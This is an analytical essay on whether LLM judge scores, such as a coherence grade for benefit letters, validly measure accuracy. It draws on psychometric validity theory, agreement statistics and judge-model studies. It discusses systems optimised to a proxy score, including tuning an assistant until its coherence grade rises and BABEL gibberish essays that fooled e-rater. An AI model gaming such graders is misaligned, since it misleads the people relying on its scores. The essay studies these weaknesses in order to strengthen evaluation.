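The pass mark was 50, so all three failed with the jury and passed comfortably with GPT-4o. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the jury gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. The jury had found irrelevant case law, misapplied rules, and nonexistent articles. Its members admitted that the texts had looked legally sound at first glance.

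Karp and colleagues say that the jury and GPT-4o broadly agreed on style. They did for GPT-4.1 and Claude, where their scores were one point apart, but they differed by five points out of ten on Bielik's text, which the jury found too terse to understand. GPT-4o barely distinguished between the judgments overall, with 5 points between its best and worst totals, compared with 29 for the jury. It was not always more lenient than the jury, giving the construction of GPT-4.1's judgment 15 points out of 20 where the jury gave 18.

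The study used only three texts, and the jury knew that machines had written them. One criterion also seems to differ between the graders. The results list it as "logic flow", but the corresponding item in GPT-4o's prompt covers the precision and enforceability of the ruling. These weaknesses don't come close to explaining the difference between 0 and 28. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o is now an old model.

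Newer judges do better on average. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used GPT-5.4-mini as its main judge, and the judge's mean grade was within 0.01 points of the mean from human reviewers who did not know who had written each solution. The reviewers typically differed from one another by 24 points on the same solution. But the means can match even when individual grades are wrong, because errors can cancel out. The judge's scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' scores on solutions written by people, but only 0.62 on those written by language models, as all the benefits assistant's letters are.

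A good reference answer can help a judge model a great deal. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, used a judge model to mark answers as correct or incorrect. Two people then checked its verdicts against official answers and agreed with 88.3% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had been too strict, often with answers that were right but vague. It passed only about 3% of the answers the people considered wrong. In Poland, GPT-4o also had the official analysis but still passed everything, perhaps because errors are easier to miss in a whole judgment than in an answer to a single question. A benefit letter falls somewhere between the two, so its provider would need to test the judge on benefit letters.

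## Validity theory and the chain of inferences from score to conformity

The tests the provider should run depend on what it wants the coherence score to mean. Editors could check a claim that 4.6 out of 5 means the letters are well organised, but caseworkers would have to check a claim that it means the decisions are right. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they had tests of traits such as anxiety but no agreed standard to compare them with.

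### Constructs and what they predict

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. The committee's main innovation was construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

An employer can use a test with wooden blocks to hire workers, without caring about blocks, as long as the scores predict who will do the job well. Job performance is the criterion, an independent standard for checking the scores. Construct validity comes in when nobody has a fully adequate criterion and the user claims that the score reflects some quality behind the answers.

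In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a forecast of sweating, that number needs no further interpretation. But once a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others can offer rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then needs more results. Suppose the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of these two explanations, only anxiety predicts this pattern.

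A nomological network, in Cronbach and Meehl's term, is the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A rough network for the coherence of benefit letters might predict that shuffling the paragraphs lowers the grade, but that replacing the tenant's income with a wrong one throughout, and changing the outcome to match, does not. For accuracy, shuffling shouldn't matter much if the tenant can still find the outcome, amount and reasons, but the wrong income should lower the grade a lot. The better a judge model measures coherence, the less its grade should change in response to errors that make a letter inaccurate.

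Users also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Microsoft and AWS use different rubrics for coherence, so their customers can disagree in the same way about whether a coherence score is valid.

Since one test can support some conclusions and not others, Cronbach and Meehl write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They put the burden of proof on the test when someone uses it in practice. Until there is evidence, they would allow its results only as suggestions to confirm by other means.

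### Messick's two threats

Samuel Messick unified the separate types of validity in 1989. His later summary, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), calls validity "an overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. A vendor who describes a coherence evaluator as "validated" therefore hasn't specified what it is valid for. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity, though other theorists dispute this.

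He names two main threats. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out something that belongs to the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores go up or down because of something that doesn't belong to it. A history test with needlessly difficult wording gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading test that uses a famous passage gives pupils who already know it scores that are too high.

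The coherence score has two problems as a measure of accuracy. It doesn't reflect whether the income, the limit and the amount are right. It also rewards good order, so a well-ordered refusal based on last year's limit can score higher than a jumbled letter that correctly grants €180.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum share of a test's variance that is irrelevant to the construct. If a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. A provider could do the same with the correlation between its coherence scores and the length of its letters, if everyone agreed that length has no bearing on coherence.

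Such agreement can be hard to reach. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power". The benefits provider could likewise argue that drafting a decision includes explaining it clearly, so that coherence is part of the task. That is a fair point, but coherence would then be only one part of the assistant's performance, and the other parts would still be unmeasured.

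### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional bodies, has the same focus on interpretations and uses. The 2014 edition sorts validity evidence into five kinds, which Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, also finds in Messick's work. For the claim that the coherence score shows accuracy, they would look roughly like this:

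- **Test content:** experts compare the rubric with the definition of accuracy, and look for anything the rubric leaves out.
- **Response processes:** researchers find out whether the judge model actually compares the income in the letter with the payslip before it picks a grade.
- **Internal structure:** the way the parts add up matches the construct. A letter needs the right outcome, amount and reasons, so a total that lets good reasons make up for a wrong amount has the wrong structure.
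- **Relations to other variables:** scores agree with other measures of accuracy and come apart from measures of different qualities, such as politeness. Psychologists often set out these correlations in a multitrait–multimethod matrix.
- **Consequences of testing:** someone examines what happens when the authority relies on the score, for instance whether caseworkers stop checking drafts.

Messick doesn't require all five kinds of evidence for every test. A developer may omit one kind if the rest make a compelling case. The provider's file contains 2,000 grades and their average, but no evidence of any of the five kinds.

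### Borsboom's dissent

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler theory in *The concept of validity*. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they wrote that a test is valid if and only if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. On this view, validity is a property of the test. People use evidence to find out whether a test is valid, but the evidence doesn't make it valid. For example, a mercury thermometer measured temperature before anyone could explain why mercury expands.

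The accuracy of a benefit letter exists in a fairly ordinary sense, at least where the regulations settle the case. The causal condition, that changes in accuracy produce changes in the score, is harder to meet. Suppose a developer takes a correct letter, changes €1,240 to €1,420, and rewrites the comparison and the outcome to match. If the coherence grade stays at 5, the letter's accuracy has changed without affecting the score.

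Coherence scores could still correlate with accuracy across many products, because a more capable model may both write better and apply rules better. Borsboom and his colleagues would not call that measurement, since the model's capability would be causing both coherence and accuracy. Cronbach and Meehl's employer would use the correlation anyway. The provider could do the same if it claimed only that coherence predicts accuracy, not that it measures it. But the provider would then have to show that the prediction works for this assistant's letters, and a correlation without a causal link can disappear when developers start tuning the assistant to raise its coherence score.

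Experimenters can test the causal condition on judge models directly by editing a text and grading it again. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) defines a judge's construct validity by its responses to two classes of edits, with a separate number for each. It applies this definition to seven judge models in four domains. The paper also takes the score's purpose into account, noting that a judge that misses a change in the strength of a claim may be perfectly adequate when strength isn't the construct being measured.

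For the benefits assistant, the theories lead to the same conclusion about the evidence now on file. They would lead to different conclusions if a later study found a stable correlation with no causal link. That correlation would not count as measurement under Borsboom's theory, but it might count as part of a larger case for validity under Messick's.

### How the theory reached machine learning

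In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommended this literature to computer scientists, who knew little of it at the time. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harms from automated systems begin when developers confuse a construct with what they use to measure it.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Many of these models used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted costs would not have found this problem.

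Another of their examples is Britain's Universal Credit system. Human Rights Watch reported that it measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that started on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have their monthly income measured as £2,000 and lose benefit as a result. Checking how well the decision letters were written would not have caught this, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught it with a simple reliability test, by moving the start date and checking whether the income stayed the same.

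Jacobs and Wallach also warn against validating one doubtful measure with another. COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that wouldn't show that arrests are a good measure of crime. Similarly, two judge models that both reward fluent prose could agree on every benefit letter and both miss an incorrect income figure.

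Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, applied the framework to judge models. They examined four common assumptions: that judge models can stand in for human raters, that they grade competently, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Early researchers had mostly relied on correlations with human ratings to validate judge models, but Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that those ratings were always valid. Three papers tested how judge models grade fluency on the same collection of summaries, but they did not define fluency consistently. One gave the judge no definition, one wrote its own, and the third used the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

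The idea that validity depends on how a score is interpreted has spread slowly. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting judge models, finds that research on these judges has often treated validity as a fixed property of the judge.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that helps to locate the mistake in the benefits provider's file. The scheme separates a background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, from the precise definition an evaluator adopts, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. The provider began with accuracy as a background concept and went straight to an instrument that a software company had built to measure coherence. If it had first written down a precise definition of accuracy, it would probably have noticed that the instrument measured something else.

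### Test takers that are not people

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", so a provider could object that the theory doesn't apply to a language model or a letter. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls construct validity "directly applicable to AI evaluation", which is the claim the provider would dispute.

Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and says that scores can describe objects and institutions as well as people. One of his examples is the quality of artistic products, and the coherence of a letter is a similar quality. His reasoning applies whether or not the letter's author has a mind. Anyone who takes a number as a sign of a quality they haven't observed may be asked for evidence. The provider makes that kind of claim when it files the score, so it can't reject the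 request on the ground that its product is a machine.

The objection is stronger when the evidence comes from people. Lawyers who write orderly judgments probably also know the law, because both take years of training, and an examiner may come to rely on that association. A language model can write orderly prose about rules it has got wrong, so the association may be much weaker for models. The Polish jury's favourable first impression of the three failed judgments fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A provider that uses psychologists' methods still has to collect its own correlations.

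Some methods also need to change for judge models. Psychologists study response processes by asking people to think aloud. A judge model will write an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what produced the grade. But a researcher can give a judge model the same letter a thousand times, with one figure changed and no memory of the earlier versions, which is impossible with a human marker.

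### Kane's argument

Messick's theory doesn't give a developer a starting point, but the measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a procedure. The developer first writes out every inference and assumption between the observed score and the final decision, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument. The developer then examines whether the evidence supports that argument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, calls this second step the validity argument.

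*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences, which a driving test can illustrate. The examiner turns what the learner does into marks (scoring). The marks from one drive stand for how the learner would do on any drive the test might have included (generalisation). Performance on test drives stands for performance when driving unsupervised, such as at night with friends in the back (extrapolation). Finally, the authority decides that this standard is good enough for a licence (the guide's "implications", or more plainly "decision").

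Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam board Cambridge Assessment, explains that Kane's "universe of generalisation" covers the tasks that the assessment could reasonably have contained. Anything beyond those tasks requires extrapolation. The boundaries aren't perfect, and Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, find limitations in the four-inference model as medical educators use it. The model is still detailed enough to show where the benefits provider's argument fails.

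Kane borrowed some vocabulary from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each inference leads to a claim and relies on a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. Backing is the evidence for the warrant, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant fails. The provider never wrote its argument down, but it would have to go something like this:

| Inference | Claim | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
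| Scoring | The 2,000 letters deserve the coherence grades they got | The judge model applies the coherence rubric correctly |
| Generalisation | Everything the assistant writes in use would average about 4.6 | The test letters are typical of all its letters |
| Extrapolation | The assistant's letters are accurate | Letters with high coherence grades usually have the right outcome, amount and reasons |
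| Decision | The assistant meets the accuracy requirement of Article 15 | This level of accuracy is appropriate for deciding housing benefit |

The provider also claims robustness, for which it needs a further extrapolation, from ordinary applications to blurred scans and missing records.

#### Scoring

For exams with human raters, *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the framework, suggests backing such as carefully selecting and training the raters and testing the wording of the questions. The benefits provider could ask trained editors to grade a few hundred letters with the same rubric, rerun the judge model to see how much its grades vary, and test several wordings of the rubric.

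The most likely rebuttal is that the judge model doesn't follow the rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance. A grade of 5 might then reflect a general impression of the letter. The provider can do a lot about this by choosing a better model, rewriting the rubric or averaging several runs.

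#### Generalisation

With 2,000 letters, sampling error is small. If the test applications are a random sample of those the authority receives, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.57 to 4.63 for the mean rating and about 93% to 95% for the share of letters rated 4 or higher.

The main backing for this inference is the sampling, so the provider has to document where the 2,000 applications came from. The most likely rebuttal is that they were easier than real ones, perhaps because the provider wrote them itself, left out self-employed applicants, or collected them before the income limit changed. The interval doesn't account for these problems. The provider can repair this inference too, by using a better sample and testing again after each important change to the assistant or the rules.

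#### Extrapolation

To support this inference, the provider would need letters that have both a coherence grade and an independent judgment of whether the decision is right, and it has none.

The provider does have a respectable reply to the objection that coherence and accuracy are obviously different things. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look much like heat. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. Later they found that thermometers agreed with one another, gave steady melting points and fitted a theory of heat, and the thermometer replaced the human sense of temperature as the standard. A measure may therefore look nothing like its construct, and may even turn out better than the criterion first used to check it. But people accepted the thermometer as the standard after a long series of successful predictions, and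 the provider has no such record.

The rebuttal is that an assistant can misread or misapply something and still write an orderly letter about it. The tenant with the swapped digits and the 90 tenants refused under last year's limit illustrate this, and the Polish exam is a real example. Karp and colleagues describe GPT-4o's written feedback there as focused more on surface features than on legal substance.

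#### Decision

Inferring conformity from an accuracy figure, even a correct one, also requires a threshold that the provider justified and set before the test.

The most likely rebuttal is that an acceptable average hides unacceptable errors, as with the self-employed applicants. Messick makes a similar complaint about the algebra test Kane used to illustrate his method. The test placed students in either a remedial course or calculus. Kane checked seven assumptions behind it, but none concerned the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others.

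### Why better grading does not help

In a passage that Reynolds quotes, Kane writes, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weakness in another. The weakest link in the argument from score to conformity is extrapolation. The provider can strengthen scoring and generalisation with familiar methods, but the decision depends on an accuracy figure that could come only from extrapolation.

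Suppose the judge model is flawless, so that all 1,880 letters rated 4 or higher are coherent, and suppose that wrong letters are as likely to be coherent as right ones. If 100 of the 2,000 letters are wrong, 94 wrong letters and 1,786 right ones are rated 4 or higher. If 400 are wrong, the numbers are 376 and 1,504. Both pairs add up to 1,880, so the file looks the same whether the assistant is wrong 5% or 20% of the time.

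Now suppose that coherence and accuracy are related, but only weakly. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, has a formula for this case. If the judge model's errors are random, then

correlation of score and accuracy = correlation of coherence and accuracy × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If coherence and accuracy correlate at 0.20 and the judge's reliability is 0.64, the score correlates at 0.16 with accuracy. A perfectly reliable judge would raise that to 0.20, and grading coherence better could not raise it further. A judge model that also checked the income against the payslip might do much better, but it would be grading something other than coherence.

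Newer techniques for improving judges have the same limit. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a risk score for individual verdicts by judge models, to help people choose which verdicts to review. It warns that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when several judges share the same errors, and that the method doesn't establish factual correctness.

Adding more studies won't necessarily help either. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences may fail to form a chain because the conclusion of one isn't the premise of the next. He mentions vendors of legal research tools who advertised that their products' design made them free of hallucinations. Researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. In the benefits case, the provider might commission one study in which editors confirm the coherence grades, and another in which caseworkers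 review drafts and 97% of the final letters are correct. Both reports could use the phrase "letter quality", but the editors assessed the organisation of raw drafts, while the second study assessed the decisions in letters that caseworkers had already corrected. Neither study establishes that a coherent raw draft is likely to be correct.

Reynolds recommends catching such gaps by comparing the two sides of every join on object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The editors' study and the caseworkers' study differ on at least the object and the outcome.

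### Three ways out

The provider could make a narrower claim by filing the coherence score only as evidence that the letters are clearly organised, which matters to tenants deciding whether to appeal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* explains that broader inferences need stronger conditions and more evidence. The narrower claim needs only the scoring and generalisation inferences, and the provider could support both within a few weeks. It would have to leave the accuracy entry blank, because it has no evidence of accuracy.

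The provider could measure accuracy directly. Qualified caseworkers could decide 400 of the test applications without seeing the assistant's letters. A script could compare their outcomes and amounts with the assistant's, and the caseworkers could then check the assistant's reasons. At half an hour per application, the initial decisions would take 200 hours. If the assistant got 380 right, its accuracy would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 92% to 97%. The provider would no longer need to infer accuracy from coherence, but it would still have to defend its sampling, the caseworkers' own decisions and the threshold.

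The hardest option is to show that coherence scores indicate accuracy. The provider would need, say, 200 letters that caseworkers had found to be wrong and 200 that they had found to be right. If 188 letters in each group scored 4 or higher, the score would be useless for this purpose. If 190 of the right letters and 60 of the wrong ones did, the score would contain information about accuracy, and the provider could use the two rates to calibrate it, though 30% of the wrong letters would still pass. The provider needs every letter's score for this comparison, so it shouldn't keep only the average.

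The developer would also have to repeat the study of how coherence scores relate to accuracy whenever the assistant changed. Cronbach and Meehl recall an old distinction between coaching that makes pupils better at school and coaching that only makes them better at the test. If the second kind raises scores, the test is a poor measure of ability. A developer who rewrites the assistant's instructions until its coherence score goes up may be doing the second kind of coaching, and the score may no longer relate to accuracy as it did before.

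By the time the provider has validated the proxy, caseworkers have already judged several hundred letters. If those letters are a random sample, the provider also has a direct estimate of accuracy. The proxy would save money only later, for example when checking thousands of letters a month between expert reviews.

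## Agreement with human raters and its limits

Companies and researchers usually defend a judge model by reporting that its grades match people's. In Kane's terms, this evidence is backing for the scoring inference, and the benefits provider could collect it within days. Its value depends on how the provider measures agreement, which letters it uses and how good the human grades are.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

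Suppose a trained editor grades 200 of the assistant's letters using the same coherence rubric as the judge model, where a grade of 4 or higher counts as a pass.

| | Editor passes | Editor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 172 | 16 | 188 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Here it is 176 out of 200, or 88%. But the judge passes 94% of the letters and the editor 90%. If each assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6% of the letters and both would fail 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6%, so they would agree on 85.2% by chance.

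Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 200 letters, kappa is (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.19 is poor. It is low because the judge failed only 4 of the 20 letters that the editor failed, as the middle column of the table shows. A script that passed every letter would agree with the editor 90% of the time, more often than the judge does, but would have a kappa of 0.

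Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with the proportion of bad letters even when the judge stays the same. A better judge that fails 80% of bad letters and passes 95% of good ones would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the letters were bad, 0.68 if 10% were bad, and 0.36 if 2% were bad. The provider should therefore publish the whole table, which shows how many bad letters there were and how many the judge missed. The judge's catch rate is uncertain when there are few bad letters. With 4 caught out of 20, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%.

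For grades on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 2 against a 5 counts as 9. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the observed total to the total expected by chance. One-point disagreements therefore count for little, which may be reasonable for essays but is less so when a 3 fails and a 4 passes.

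### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models from nine providers and compared the models with existing labels in three test sets. For each judgment, a model chose the better of two answers. The labels in MT-Bench record which answer human experts preferred, while those in JudgeBench record which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer.

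On MT-Bench, the judges' exact agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge, including the newest.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. That can't be the whole explanation, because with chance at a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap may come from how the judges handled ties, since the exact-agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them. To interpret "85% agreement" in a compliance file, a reader needs to know which items the percentage leaves out.

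The judges' ranking also depended on the test set. These are the kappas and ranks of four of them:

| Judge model | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) |

The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15. Some of this movement means little, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that tiny differences change the order. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on correctness is low. A provider that chose Llama for its agreement with human preferences would get a judge that often prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

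Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on both test sets, so the same judge can do well on both preference and correctness. These results come from pairwise comparisons with the models' reasoning switched off or minimized. A judge that grades one letter at a time with full reasoning could do better or worse.

Norman and colleagues also reran the judges on identical inputs. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When they presented each pair in both orders, answers in one position won about 69% of the time instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a milder position bias. These were the only two judges with reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10 (the distance from an even split),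 so the combination isn't typical, but it shows that rerunning a judge can't reveal an error the judge makes every time.

Reruns are still necessary because a single measurement of agreement can be a fluke. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three judge models pick the best answer to a set of questions 100 times, changing only the random seed between runs. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, but was between 0.40 and 0.47 in half of the runs. Newer models may vary less.

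### Reliability statistics that describe the texts

Some statistics from classical test theory need neither human labels nor a second run, which makes them attractive to a provider short of time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three of these statistics and finds that none of them measures the judge alone.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu decided which of them each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.7% of those verdicts wrong, almost always by accepting a fact that was missing. Zhu calculated each statistic from the judge's verdicts and again from the correct ones, which are what a perfect judge would have returned. With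 a pass mark of five facts, the results were:

| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 (Kuder–Richardson formula 20) measures internal consistency. It is high when answers that contain one fact on the checklist tend to contain the others too. A judge that made no mistakes would also get 0.52, so the figure doesn't measure the judge's reliability. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. If the benefits assistant's letters were all about equally good, KR-20 would be low no matter how well the judge graded them.

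The other two statistics don't measure the probability of a correct decision, though they are easily mistaken for it. The dependability index is the average squared distance of the answers' estimated true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for the scores they actually got. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten facts as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often an answer's result would match its result on the whole pool. Neither calculation uses the correct verdicts. The fallible judge scores higher than the perfect one on both measures, which couldn't happen if they measured the accuracy of a judge's decisions.

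Zhu tested only one judge, on artificial answers, and left out the 30 answers for which it gave no usable verdicts. Counting all of those as wrong decisions would lower the last figure for Claude from 0.928 to 0.795. But the argument about the statistics doesn't depend on these numbers. Zhu concludes that a developer needs correct labels, or has to vary the wording of the judge's instructions, to learn about the judge itself.

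### Texts that are hard to judge

A respectable correlation with human grades can hide disagreement about which texts are difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had graded every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency with the article. Cong and colleagues had 17 judge models do the same.

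They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists use to separate the quality of a performance from the strictness of the people who grade it. If P(c) is the probability that a rater gives grade c, then

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the severity of the criterion, and τ the difficulty of moving from grade c to the next. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and the machine grades, and measured how far the actual grades were from the predicted ones. They call a summary hard to judge on a criterion when this gap is large.

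People and judge models agreed moderately about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for hardness was only 0.09. When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven largest judges and the three experts, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

Judge models and people differed most on coherence and factual consistency. With each group's median as the cut-off for "hard", 75% of the summaries were hard for the models on factual consistency, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. A provider that files a coherence score from these judges is therefore using them on a criterion where their grades are fairly predictable. To measure accuracy, the provider would need the judges to compare a text with its source, where their grades were least predictable.

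Cong and colleagues could partly predict which summaries would be easy for people and hard for the judge models. For factual consistency, useful clues included the number of digits and negations, both of which are common in benefit letters. However, a grade's predictability doesn't show whether it is correct. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so leading models may be much better at checking facts.

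### The human standard

Most of these comparisons use human grades as the standard, and that standard can be weak. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language generation, which found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all and gave raters vague instructions. In another study they cite, practitioners were unsure what expertise their raters needed. Expertise matters for benefit letters because two crowd workers who had never heard of the exception for carers could agree that letter D is complete.

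The three papers that disagreed about the meaning of fluency also used SummEval, and Chehbouni and colleagues show that later studies changed its scales and procedures too. The original raters saw five summaries at a time and graded them from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked judge models to grade summaries one by one or to compare two, and used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. They then compared the results with the original human grades, although the people and the models had done different tasks.

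Disagreement among human raters makes the results harder to interpret. It usually lowers a judge's measured agreement, because nobody can match two people who contradict each other. Testing companies correct for this with a formula, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, state as

correlation with the true score = correlation with one rater / √(correlation between two raters)

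The "true score" is the average grade a text would get from many raters. If the judge model's grades correlate at 0.60 with one editor's, and two editors' grades correlate at 0.64 with each other, the corrected correlation is 0.60 divided by the square root of 0.64, or 0.75. This corrects for random disagreement between editors but not for mistakes they share. If every editor overlooks the same error, the true score won't reflect it. Agreement can also be too high, for instance because the judge and the editors all give longer letters higher grades.

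### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Testing companies had to decide when a machine may replace a human marker long before judge models existed. In the 1960s Ellis Page proposed grading essays by computer using proxies. For example, a program could count uncommon words because it couldn't judge word choice directly. E-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, still worked this way in the 2010s. It counted grammatical errors, measured features such as word length and paragraph structure, and combined them in a formula fitted to human grades.

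The rules for accepting such programs came largely from three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published in 2012. Casabianca and colleagues report that these thresholds have had wide use:

- The machine's quadratic weighted kappa or correlation with human grades is at least 0.70.
- The machine's kappa with a human rater is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
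- The average machine grade and the average human grade differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The figure of 0.70 comes from the idea that the machine should account for about half the variance in the grades, since 0.70² is 0.49. Williamson and colleagues asked for five kinds of evidence, and agreement was only one of them. They also wanted developers to examine whether the program suited the test's purpose, how its grades related to independent measures, whether they generalised across tasks, and how they affected different groups of test takers.

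A program can pass the agreement tests and still predict true scores badly. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the machine's weighted kappa with human grades was 0.86 and the machine and human averages differed by 0.01 standard deviations. Both figures are well within the limits, but the machine's grades reduced the squared error in predicting true scores by only 25% compared with giving every answer the average grade.

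#### High marks for nonsense

In 2014 Les Perelman, a retired director of university writing programmes, and three students built the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, where e-rater graded them. He reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that 16 essays got the top grade of 6 and none got less than 4. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

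E-rater could match human grades on student essays by measuring length and vocabulary, because students who write long essays with unusual words often write well in other respects too. Testing on student essays therefore did little to reveal this weakness. BABEL essays were long and used unusual words but had no meaning, so E-rater's scores no longer matched human grades.

ETS did not dispute the basic finding. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays and ran them through e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version was somewhat stricter, but its grades were still, in their words, "much higher than deserved".

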